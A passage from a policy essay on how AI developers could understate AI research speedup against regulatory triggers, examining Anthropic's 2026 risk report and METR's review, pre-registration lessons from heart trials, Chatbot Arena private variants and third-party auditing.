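Carmakers caused some of this by using every tolerance in the test, for example in how they prepared the car. Some of it came from the test itself, which included a lot of standing still, so technology that switches the engine off at a stop helped more in the laboratory than on most roads. The EU then introduced a more realistic test, but the ICCT found the gap growing again, from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022 among cars in Germany.

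A fixed list of AI research tasks could become unrepresentative in the same way. Suppose a regulator writes the list in 2026 and researchers later hand whole new kinds of work to AI. The speedup measured on the old tasks would be modest while the real speedup rose. A firm could also improve its tools mainly for work outside the list. Redrawing the sample every period deals with this but makes reports harder to compare, so the firm should also time some of the old tasks.

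### A sampling rule

A regulator who wants a task-uplift number could write the rule roughly like this:

1. The firm lists all research work from the past three months, including work that AI did alone, with the hours people spent on each kind. It also gives the shares for a fixed earlier year.
2. A random draw picks the tasks in proportion to those earlier hours, and a separate draw picks the people. Managers can't swap either.
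3. "Without AI" means without any language model, including older ones, unless the rule names a version that stays the same.
4. The clock covers each person's own time until a colleague accepts the work, with review and repairs on both sides. The firm reports elapsed time next to it.
5. The multiple is total hours without AI divided by total hours with it. Staff surveys and code counts go in the same report.
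6. The firm counts every refusal, withheld task and unfinished task, and shows what the multiple would be if they were included.

A multiple calculated from the earlier hours covers only the old work, so it leaves out tasks that AI has made worthwhile. A regulator concerned about those tasks should also ask for the multiple on the current mix, because the true speedup usually lies between the two figures.

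The last item needs some guesswork, so a range is more honest than a single figure. Suppose a body of work would take 100 hours by hand. Developers allow 60 hours' worth to be timed, and those tasks show a multiple of 1.2. They withhold the other 40 hours' worth, which they expect AI to do ten times faster. If they are right, all the work would take 54 hours with AI, a multiple of 1.85. If the withheld work is like the rest, the multiple is 1.2. Developers tend to be too optimistic, so the truth probably lies somewhere between.

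The easiest sign of cherry-picking to spot is a mix of tasks that doesn't match the firm's other records. Suppose time sheets show that coding takes 40% of research hours, but only 10 of 50 sampled tasks are coding. If each task represents the same number of hours, a random sample would include 10 or fewer coding tasks only about twice in 1,000 draws. The mismatch doesn't prove intent, since the time sheets may be wrong, but the firm should have to explain it.

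People left out of the sample are harder to spot, because a report usually describes only those who took part. A regulator can compare the list of participants with the firm's records of who uses the most AI computing power. If the heaviest users are absent, the multiple is probably too low. The regulator should also check whether the firm switched from averages to medians, or from measuring speed to measuring value, in the same report where the old measure would have crossed the trigger.

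## Comparing the published wording with the internal estimate

A firm can choose its baseline, tasks and sample honestly and still shade the result in the sentence that reports it. Outsiders can rarely check for this, because they usually see only that sentence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an exception, because METR read both a private version and the public one and published a review in November.

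### The public version

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, and the report covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The changes listed in the report include an updated threshold for automating AI research, and the wording in force on 15 July was a week old.

Anthropic credited AI with a significant speedup of its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes the report. The newsletter writer Nicholas Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. METR's October assessment reached much the same view of the causes.

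Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, and its best task-based tests had saturated, so they could no longer measure much improvement. The speedup estimate therefore probably mattered more to the argument than it would have a year earlier.

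On the day of publication, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) passed on the published wording, describing "early signs" of acceleration and reporting that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Readers of that story couldn't have told whether the company's own estimate of the speedup was 1.2 or 1.97.

### The private version

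Anthropic was less sure in private. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate was just below a factor of 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. The company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures already in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. A leading indicator is a quantity that changes before the models themselves improve, such as how fast researchers complete experiments. To use invented numbers, if researchers used to finish 300 experiments a month and now finish 591, the multiple is 591 ÷ 300 = 1.97. The calculation requires both counts, so a reader who has only the words "less than 2" can't do it.

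METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL quotes it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but, according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. So METR's staff mostly agreed with the public report about which side of 2 the number fell on, but objected that the report didn't show how close to 2 it was.

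### How many true sentences fit 1.97

At 1.97 times its old pace, a firm makes two years' worth of its earlier progress in about 371 days, compared with 365 days at exactly twice the old pace. No method of measuring AI research can detect that six-day difference.

Suppose a firm's best estimate is 1.97, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 2.8, about as wide as METR's range for its October benchmark estimate. If the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the true multiple has about a 47% chance of being 2 or more. If the firm suspects, as Anthropic did, that its estimate is too high and lowers it to 1.9, the chance is still about 39%.

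All of these sentences are true of that one estimate:

| Sentence | What the firm does with the estimate | Who has used something similar |
|---|---|---|
| "Not yet by a factor of 2" | Compares 1.97 with 2 and leaves out the range | Anthropic in public, August |
| "Roughly 2" | Rounds to the nearest tenth | METR, as a suggested wording |
| "Plausibly more than 2" | Points to the upper half of the range | Anthropic in private, August |
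| "At least 1.4" | Gives only the bottom of the range | Anthropic in a September system card, with 1.5 |
| "Between 1.4 and 2.8" | Gives the range without a central figure | METR, alongside a central figure |

A regulator with a trigger of 2 would do nothing after reading "not yet by a factor of 2" but would probably contact the firm after reading "roughly 2".

If a rule doesn't mention rounding, rounding alone can determine whether a firm reaches the threshold. In the French profit-sharing case, rounding to whole workers would have lifted both of the employer's counts, 49.98 and 49.67, to the threshold of 50. A rule on speedups could apply the threshold to the unrounded figure and require the firm to publish that figure to two decimal places next to its range. Two decimals suggest more precision than anyone has, but the range shows the uncertainty, and publishing them is better than letting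 each firm round in whichever direction suits it.

Leaving out the uncertainty range matters more than rounding. Research speed is hard to measure, so when a firm's estimate is anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.5, the true multiple may be on either side of the threshold of 2. If the firm publishes only its best guess and that guess is slightly below 2, it appears not to have reached the threshold when it may have. One remedy is to make the trigger a probability, so that the consequence follows once the firm estimates, say, a one-in-four chance that its multiple is 2 or more.

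But then a firm has a reason to shade the width of the range. A firm with a best estimate of 1.8 and a range of 1.3 to 2.5 has about a 27% chance that its true speedup is 2 or above. If it trims the range to 1.5 to 2.1, perhaps by counting only the noise in each score, the calculated chance falls to about 11%. The rule would therefore have to list the kinds of uncertainty that the range must cover, including the choice of models and of scale.

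### A month between the cut-off and publication

The word "yet" in Anthropic's sentence referred to 15 July, but the public read it on 14 August. Zvi Mowshowitz remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

Suppose a firm's multiple rises steadily from 1.5 in mid-January to 1.97 in mid-July, the report's cut-off date. It passes 2 before the end of July and reaches about 2.05 in mid-August, when the report comes out. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true on the cut-off date but false on the day of publication. A rising number that is already close to a threshold can cross it in the month between the two dates.

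A 186-page report needs a cut-off date, and Anthropic's was not obviously convenient for the company. The report covered Model 2, its strongest model at the time, and Model 3 came too late for any reasonable cut-off. A firm could still easily avoid the problem by putting the date in the sentence itself and adding the latest available figure on the day it publishes.

The outside assessment took longer to appear. METR's view that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. By then Anthropic had finished training two stronger models.

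### Which indicator gets into the sentence

In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) criticized the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it, and recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators. The August report improved on this by addressing acceleration and using leading indicators. METR could calculate 1.97 only because the report included the figures.

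A firm with several indicators can also choose which number to quote. thezvi points out that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, on the company's benchmark index, or roughly a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. A firm could quote the index to make Model 2 look like a small step, or the other test to impress investors.

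Even the second result can be reported as a larger or smaller gain. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than the previous model, Mythos 5, and 8 points higher than the previous best, the older Mythos Preview, which scored 54.8% on the same test. Anthropic's report contains these scores, so the company didn't hide them, but a reader who saw only one of the gains would get a different idea of how fast models were improving.

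The choice between leading and lagging indicators matters especially for a threshold like Anthropic's, which counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. Benchmark scores lag because a model can be tested only after the research behind it is done. A leading indicator of 1.97 is information about models that don't exist yet. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes the present and leaves open whether Anthropic expected to reach 2 with its next few models. Someone assessing a report under such a rule should look for separate statements on the current pace and the expected pace.

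### What redaction explains

Anthropic's private report contained an estimate, a view on which way the estimate was likely to be wrong, and an admission that the true figure might exceed 2. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it redacted METR's November assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason makes sense for details of training methods, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the admission, since a competitor can't learn how to get a speedup from knowing its size.

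However, a rival that learns Anthropic's research has doubled in speed may spend more on automating its own, even without knowing the method. Investors and customers would also care about the figure.

But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review of the risk report, and it let METR publish both the 1.97 and the private wording. So by November the company can't have thought the figure or the wording especially dangerous to release. Unless they had become less sensitive because research had moved on, it is hard to see why they couldn't have appeared in August.

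Removing the evidence for a speedup estimate from a public report makes the estimate harder to verify, but removing its range or the firm's own doubts about it changes what readers believe. A rule could let firms redact the evidence while requiring the public version to carry the same estimate, range and verdict as the private one. The regulator would receive both versions and could compare them in a few minutes.

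### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied to METR on the day it published. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

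He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping rivals accelerate would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off, said he believed Anthropic had made the right call, and added that the company was still weighing the pros and cons. His post doesn't mention METR's finding that the August report understated the acceleration.

McCandlish also stressed that Anthropic had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and that METR was free to reach its own conclusions. The dates support his account, since METR's access to internal data began on 12 August, two days before the risk report came out. It would have been odd for Anthropic to invite in the one group likely to notice if it had planned to mislead people about the number.

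METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic had to summarize that evidence for the public in one sentence, and "not yet by a factor of 2" fairly described the central estimate.

### The threshold decision in November

McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress, including where it stood against its policy. The decision on the threshold came first, in a document for investors. Anthropic revised its share-offering document twice in about two weeks. Zinner, whose article lists a bot as second author, quotes the successive versions:

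| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's wording on the speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Share-offering document | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past identified an acceleration only afterwards |
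| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models |

The last two entries can both be true. The system card covers one model, while Anthropic based its 10 November decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", using the part of its threshold that counts an expected doubling. The amendment doesn't give a figure for the expected acceleration, name the future models or state when they will arrive. METR's redacted evidence included forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the basis of the decision.

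The November wording was more forthcoming than the August wording, which may be partly because three more months of evidence had come in, including two more models. The November document was also written for investors, who can sue an American company that leaves a material risk out of a share-offering document. It is harder to sue over a cautious sentence in a voluntary safety report. French firms were also more accurate in the declarations that carried heavy fines. Anthropic's documents can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of the new evidence, because both changed at once.

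Anthropic didn't publicise the decision much. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom as of 12 November. The promised analysis wasn't on its policy page either, where the latest entry was still the August risk report. Anthropic repeated in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it planned to publish more soon on overall trends, and wrote in the amendment that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

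### Whether the August wording was shading

The estimate was close to a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself, and the published sentence put it below that threshold without mentioning how close it was. A firm that was shading its estimate would write the same thing as a firm reporting its best guess, because the best guess was under 2, and nothing METR published establishes intent.

Anthropic had a fairly weak motive to understate its speedup. If it had declared the threshold crossed in August, no law would have obliged it to do anything. Its policy would have required outside review if the redactions were significant, but METR was already starting a review. Anthropic also had a share sale coming, which gave it some reason to make its progress look fast.

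The pressure is more likely to come from embarrassment than from any formal consequence. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains that Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its AI development, by the time it reached the threshold. Declaring the threshold crossed would have led people to ask whether those measures were ready.

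Past mistakes also hint at a bias towards understating risk. Anthropic's handling of its February staff survey leaned towards less risk, and the public version in August leaned towards less risk than the evidence behind it. But two cases can't prove a bias, because if each report were equally likely to err either way, both would understate risk one time in four. In both cases METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk.

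It would be more telling to know what Anthropic would have written if its estimate had been 2.03 with the same range. If it would have written "already by a factor of 2", the August sentence followed a consistent rule of reporting the central estimate. If it would have written "around 2, with great uncertainty", the company holds numbers above the line to a stricter standard of proof than numbers below it. Nobody can tell from one report, but over several years a regulator could compare how a firm words results just below a trigger and results just above it, and see whether the caveats appear only in the latter.

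A legal trigger would make a case like this harder to detect. Anthropic's staff could write "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2" in a private report because little depended on it. If that sentence could bring an audit or a halt to training, and a regulator could demand to see it, the company's lawyers would probably have it removed from the private version too, and comparing the two documents would no longer reveal the discrepancy. The underlying figures, from which METR got its 1.97, are harder to soften than the prose, so a rule should require firms to submit them with the report.

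## Registering the method before the data are seen

The firm in the first worked example could report 1.6, 2.0, 2.0 or 2.5 because it chose its baseline and window after seeing all four answers. Under pre-registration, a firm files its full method and decision rule with a third party before anyone sees the data. The method is detailed enough for a stranger to get the same number from the same records, and the third party dates the document and keeps a copy. When the measurement window closes, the firm runs that method and reports the result, and the third party checks the report against the document.

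Registering the method in advance prevents a firm from choosing among results. Suppose a firm's true multiple is 2.1 and it has four defensible methods, each of which can independently be off by about 0.2 either way. If it registers one method, it gets a number under 2 about 31% of the time, compared with about 77% if it runs all four and reports the lowest. The difference would be smaller in practice because real methods use the same scores and so tend to err together.

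A firm that registers its method before seeing the data still chooses which method to register. Its best stretch is always at least as fast as its average, so registering the best stretch as the baseline will give the lower speedup whatever its models do next. But a four-month window gives a lower number than a twelve-month one only if progress slows towards the end of the year, which the firm can't be sure of in advance. Registration therefore makes it much harder to shade the number through the window, but does very little to prevent shading through the baseline.

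### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has the most experience with this. A clinical trial has a primary outcome, the main result it sets out to measure, such as deaths or heart attacks. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had registered their outcomes before publication, and all of the later ones had.

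Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, which is close to the old rate.

But other things changed around 2000 too. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Ordinary heart care also improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparisons in the later trials as an explanation, because about 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo. They don't claim that registration caused the drop. Every earlier trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so their comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of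 the other changes.

Another weakness is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it registered before publication, even if it had already begun. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the US registry, so they must have registered partway through. That may not matter much in medicine, where researchers often don't learn which treatment is working better until the end. But an AI company can see each new model's scores within days, so if it registers halfway through the window, it has already seen half the results.

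### Trials that switched outcomes anyway

Registration also fails if nobody compares the report with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The trials correctly reported 76% of their registered primary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial on average, without disclosing that these weren't in their plans.

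Fifty-eight of the 67 trials broke a reporting guideline that all five journals had endorsed. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

Other studies found less switching. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, cites one that found mismatched primary outcomes in 46 of 147 properly registered trials (31%) and another that found switching in 39 of 216 cancer trials (18%). Some of this is probably carelessness, since an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues describe found that switching favoured significant results in only about half of the trials where this could be checked.

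Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correct if the published paper declared the change, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan. They added two outcomes to their own study after it had started, and declared both. A speedup rule could likewise accept changes that firms declare. Checking a trial took them one to seven hours, and a regulator with a handful of AI reports a year could easily spare that time.

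### Private variants on an AI leaderboard

AI companies have already had the chance to run many measurements and publish the best. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers and ranks models by which answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

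Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper acknowledges that several members of the team work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected to the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a score, because the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. Its own analysis put the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. LMArena also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, and that any company could test as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting.

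LMArena is right about the 100 points. The paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. But the overlapping margins don't rebut the main criticism, because a company that can publish the best of many tries benefits from this kind of noise. The first copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If that is the usual 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average, until fresh votes corrected it.

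Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a company can improve its Arena rank by publicly entering identical copies of a model, because each copy gets another chance at a lucky run of votes. This holds even if voters behave exactly as Arena's statistical model assumes. When they wrote, the top model beat the 20th-ranked model only 58% of the time, so a little luck could move a model several places.

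### What has changed since

Arena has tightened some of its rules. In April 2025 it emerged that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of autumn 2026, requires a company that lists a model before its release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If a company tested a model privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. LMArena had originally proposed marking scores this way only for companies that tested more than ten models at once.

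Companies may still test several private variants. They can withdraw a variant before the test ends, and Arena sends the results only to them. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently, but Arena hasn't adopted that.

Outsiders still don't know how many privately tested variants lie behind a published score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. On a different leaderboard, they found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be convincing even with no hidden variants. One of the other three stopped being convincing once they assumed three hidden variants. The number a lead can survive depends on how alike the variants are. In their scenarios, 27 similar variants had the same effect as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

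A regulator can't tell how strong the evidence from a reported speedup is without knowing how many times the firm measured it. Suppose a firm's true multiple is 2 and its measurements are about as noisy as METR's estimate for Anthropic. A single measurement would come out at 1.5 or lower about 3.5% of the time, so a report of 1.5 would be good evidence that the true multiple was below 2. But if the firm made ten independent measurements and reported the lowest, it would report 1.5 or lower about 30% of the time, so the same report would be much weaker evidence.

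### A model registration

This registration is for the invented firm whose models scored 100, 107, 121, 128 and 142 between January 2023 and January 2026. The firm files it with the regulator on 31 January 2025, after seeing the score of 121 but before seeing the scores of 128 and 142.

| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Pace of progress on the index, in points a year, divided by the baseline pace. Task uplift is a second figure and never replaces the first. |
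| Baseline | January 2023 to January 2025, average pace: 10.5 points a year. |
| Window | January 2025 to January 2026. |
| Models counted | Every model that beats the firm's previous best, released or not, from the first day a research team relies on it. |
| Tasks | The index's benchmarks as of 31 January 2025. For task uplift, the regulator draws tasks at random from a full list of research work. |
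| Weights | The index's own weights on that date. For task uplift, the hours people spent on each kind of work in 2022. |
| Missing data | The firm has 30 days to repeat a failed test. If a score is still missing, it calculates the multiple with the highest and lowest plausible scores, and the higher multiple counts. |
| Analysis code | The complete program, which the regulator has already run on made-up scores. |
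| Log | Every run of the analysis on real scores, with its date and result. |
| Decision rule | The firm has reached the trigger if the estimated chance of a multiple of 2 or more is at least 25%, by the registered formula. |
| Alternative methods | The multiple under each method on the regulator's list, in the same report. |

Without the missing-data rule, a firm could drop its January 2026 model after a failed test and report a multiple of about 0.7 instead of 2.0.

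Testing the code on made-up scores exposes mistakes before anyone knows which way they push the result, which guards against the sincere bias described earlier.

A year later, the firm's table of alternative methods might look like this. It assumes that customers got the January 2026 model in April and that AI caused 80% of the rise in pace.

| Method | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Registered method | 2.0 |
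| Last six months as the window | 2.7 |
| Fastest year as the baseline | 1.5 |
| Last six months and fastest year | 2.0 |
| Public release dates instead of staff access | 1.6 |
| Hardest tasks spaced 20% further apart | 2.3 |
| Hardest tasks spaced 20% closer together | 1.7 |
| AI's share only (pace divided by what it would be without AI) | 1.7 |

If the firm had registered the fastest year as its baseline, its headline number would have been 1.5, and the regulator would have seen at once that this was the lowest in the table. The regulator has to write the list of methods, because a firm that wrote its own could leave out the two highest rows. The regulator also shouldn't count how many rows are above and below 2, since several rows can repeat nearly the same choice.

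Applying the trigger to the highest number in the table would make extra analyses useless for shading. Hays and colleagues propose something similar for leaderboards. Each company ranks its own models, and when the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores, so extra copies don't help. Using the highest number would be too harsh for a speedup rule, because it will often come from the noisiest method. Here it would be the six-month window's 2.7. The table is more useful for deciding what to ask the firm about.

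### The decision rule at the threshold

Whether METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, reaches a trigger of 2 depends on the decision rule.

| Decision rule | Does 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) reach the trigger? | Lowest estimate that would |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate is 2 or more | No | 2.0 |
| The whole range is at 2 or above | No | About 2.5 |
| Any part of the range reaches 2 | Yes | About 1.4 |
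| The chance of 2 or more is at least 25% | Yes, the chance is about 40% | About 1.75 |

The last column assumes that the range keeps the same proportions as the estimate changes. All four rules are defensible, and a firm that chose after seeing an estimate of 1.9 could pick either of the first two and stay below the trigger. The fairest rule depends partly on who should have to prove their case when the range includes the trigger, and that depends on the consequence of crossing it.

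The model registration uses the last rule, so the firm would have reached the trigger. The 40% assumes that the true multiple is equally likely to be above or below 1.9, with larger errors possible on the high side. Centring the errors on the middle of the range instead, about 2.05 on a logarithmic scale, gives 56%. Both figures are above 25%, but only the second would meet a 50% rule, so the registration has to include the formula.

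The registration also has to fix the number of measurements, or the firm could keep measuring until it got a number below 2. The registration could allow one repeat on a set date and require the firm to combine both sets of data.

### Firms that already know the answer

A firm can run twenty methods on its old scores and register the one that usually gives the lowest speedup. This is the same kind of selection as a company testing private variants, only done earlier. It makes a low number more likely, especially if the firm already has a strong model in training, but doesn't guarantee one, because next year's scores may behave differently.

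Anthropic can't meaningfully register a method for the period covered by its promised analysis of its own pace, because it has already seen its scores and METR's 1.9. This is a problem even if the company has no wish to shade the result. It could still register a method for the next year.

The regulator can instead write one registration and impose it on every developer. But it knows much less than the firms do, so it would have to consult them about which index works and how to date an internal model. Firms that had run pilots would argue for whatever suited them, using data that only they had. A single method would also fit some firms badly, such as one that happened to be slow during the baseline years.

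The regulator could also approve several methods and draw one at random after the window closes. That would defeat most pilots, but a firm might then have to halt a training run because of a random draw, which courts and companies would probably not accept.

### Methods that go out of date

AI research can change enough within a year to make a method unreliable. If a firm had registered METR's original trial design in early 2025, the resulting number would have meant little, partly because many developers now use AI agents to work on several tasks at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

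A registration needs to allow amendments, each with a date and a reason, and the firm should report the result under both the old and new versions. People who measure AI already do some of this. METR published both its original and its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences. The 12 October entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains both the old and new ways of scoring how reliably AI agents run computer commands. The old rules had sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures, so Arena replaced them with an AI judge.

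Reporting results under both the old and new methods doesn't help much once the models have mastered every benchmark in the old index, because the old result is then worthless and the firm chose the new method after seeing some of the data. The date on an amendment doesn't prove much either, because staff can use a new model for weeks before anyone formally scores it, and by then they will have a good idea of how strong it is.

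### Tasks a firm can train for

If the registered tasks are public, a firm can train its models on similar ones. To test how much this helps, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. When that data made up 70% of the mix instead of none, the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with an AI judge, and so can't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. But the result is relevant here because a speedup rule's task list would also be fixed.

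A firm that wants a low multiple can train for the list early, to raise its starting score, and then spend the following year on work that isn't on the list.

A third party could write the tasks and keep them secret, publishing only how many there are and what kind of work they cover. The firm could not then train for particular tasks or avoid them. But somebody still has to run the tasks on the firm's models, and a company that hosts its own model can see every prompt sent to it. Singh and colleagues describe how companies can collect test prompts this way on Arena.

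The third party would therefore need new tasks after each test, and if the new ones were slightly harder, the firm would seem to have slowed down. Secret task sets also tend to be small, because good research tasks are expensive to write. With 100 tasks and a model that solves about half of them, the score is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. The gap between two such models is uncertain by about 7 points, which could be as large as the progress the regulator is trying to measure.

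## Having outsiders repeat the measurement

A registered method helps only if someone outside the firm checks that the firm followed it. The lightest check is to read the firm's report, and the most thorough is to run the whole measurement again. More thorough checks need more access and catch more kinds of shading, but even a full rerun misses some.

### Four levels of checking

A careful reader with no access beyond the published report can catch arithmetic mistakes, a baseline whose dates have moved since last year, or a multiple that doesn't fit the firm's other public figures. Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's published code count is about as much as an outsider can do with public numbers. Suppose the invented firm whose models' scores rose from 100 to 142 reports a multiple of 1.5, measured against its fastest year. A reader can ask what the multiple would be against the average year,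 but can't calculate it without the five scores.

An outsider who reads the firm's private report can also notice if the public version has softer wording, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. But reading the report doesn't check the firm's numbers. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

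To recompute the number, an outsider needs the firm's score logs, dates and analysis code. This catches invented figures and honest mistakes, but it won't catch a biased method, because an outsider who applies the firm's method to the firm's logs will also get 1.5. It also depends on the logs being complete, which the outsider can test by comparing them with records the firm keeps for other reasons. If the firm's computing bills show ten large training runs and its score log lists nine models, the outsider should ask about the missing one.

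The outsider can catch a convenient baseline or sample only by choosing the method. That takes the same records, plus the power to decide which tasks the firm times, which people it samples and which alternative calculations it runs. The outsider would see that the invented firm's scores also give 2.0 and 2.7, and could ask why the firm reported the lowest figure. But the firm's staff would still run the tests, and they could lower the multiple by retesting only the January 2025 model.

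METR's October assessment of Anthropic was mostly a check of this kind. METR decided where to split the company's history and tried several assumptions about task difficulty, but it used scores that Anthropic supplied. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi, two Anthropic researchers also spent substantial time collecting data and doing analysis for the project. METR probably couldn't have managed without them, because an outsider doesn't know what records exist, but it means Anthropic helped assemble the evidence used to assess it.

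To repeat the measurement, an outsider needs access to the firm's models, including unreleased ones, and enough computing power to test them. To measure task uplift, the outsider also needs the firm to tell staff to take part in a trial. Repeating the measurement catches wrong scores and uneven testing, but not a model the outsider has never heard of, work the firm has moved to an affiliate, or a slowdown that lasts only as long as the measurement. Remeasuring last year's pace also requires last year's models, so a rule should make firms keep every model that enters the baseline.

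The outsider's measurement is also noisy. If the firm's estimate and the outsider's are each as uncertain as METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic, and their errors are unrelated, two honest estimates of the same multiple would differ by a factor of more than 1.55 about one time in 20. A firm that reports 1.6 when the outsider gets 2.4, a factor of 1.5, may therefore not have shaded its number. If a firm's true multiple were always 2.1 and it shaded its reports to an average of 1.8, it would take about nine comparisons for the gap to stand out clearly.

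Recomputing from the same records doesn't have this problem. If the firm gets 1.8 and the outsider gets 2.1 from identical logs, the difference must come from a particular choice in the calculation, and the two sides can find it quickly. So a regulator who can afford an independent measurement should still have someone recompute the firm's number.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All of this assumes that the outsider wants to find the right answer. The best evidence on what makes an auditor honest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India.

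Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

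Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Even the average price of about 24,000 rupees was less than the cost of taking all the readings at most of the factories, so some auditors were presumably making up numbers. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and barely looked at them.

The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to use private audit firms. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose half of them for a new system with four changes:

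- The factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
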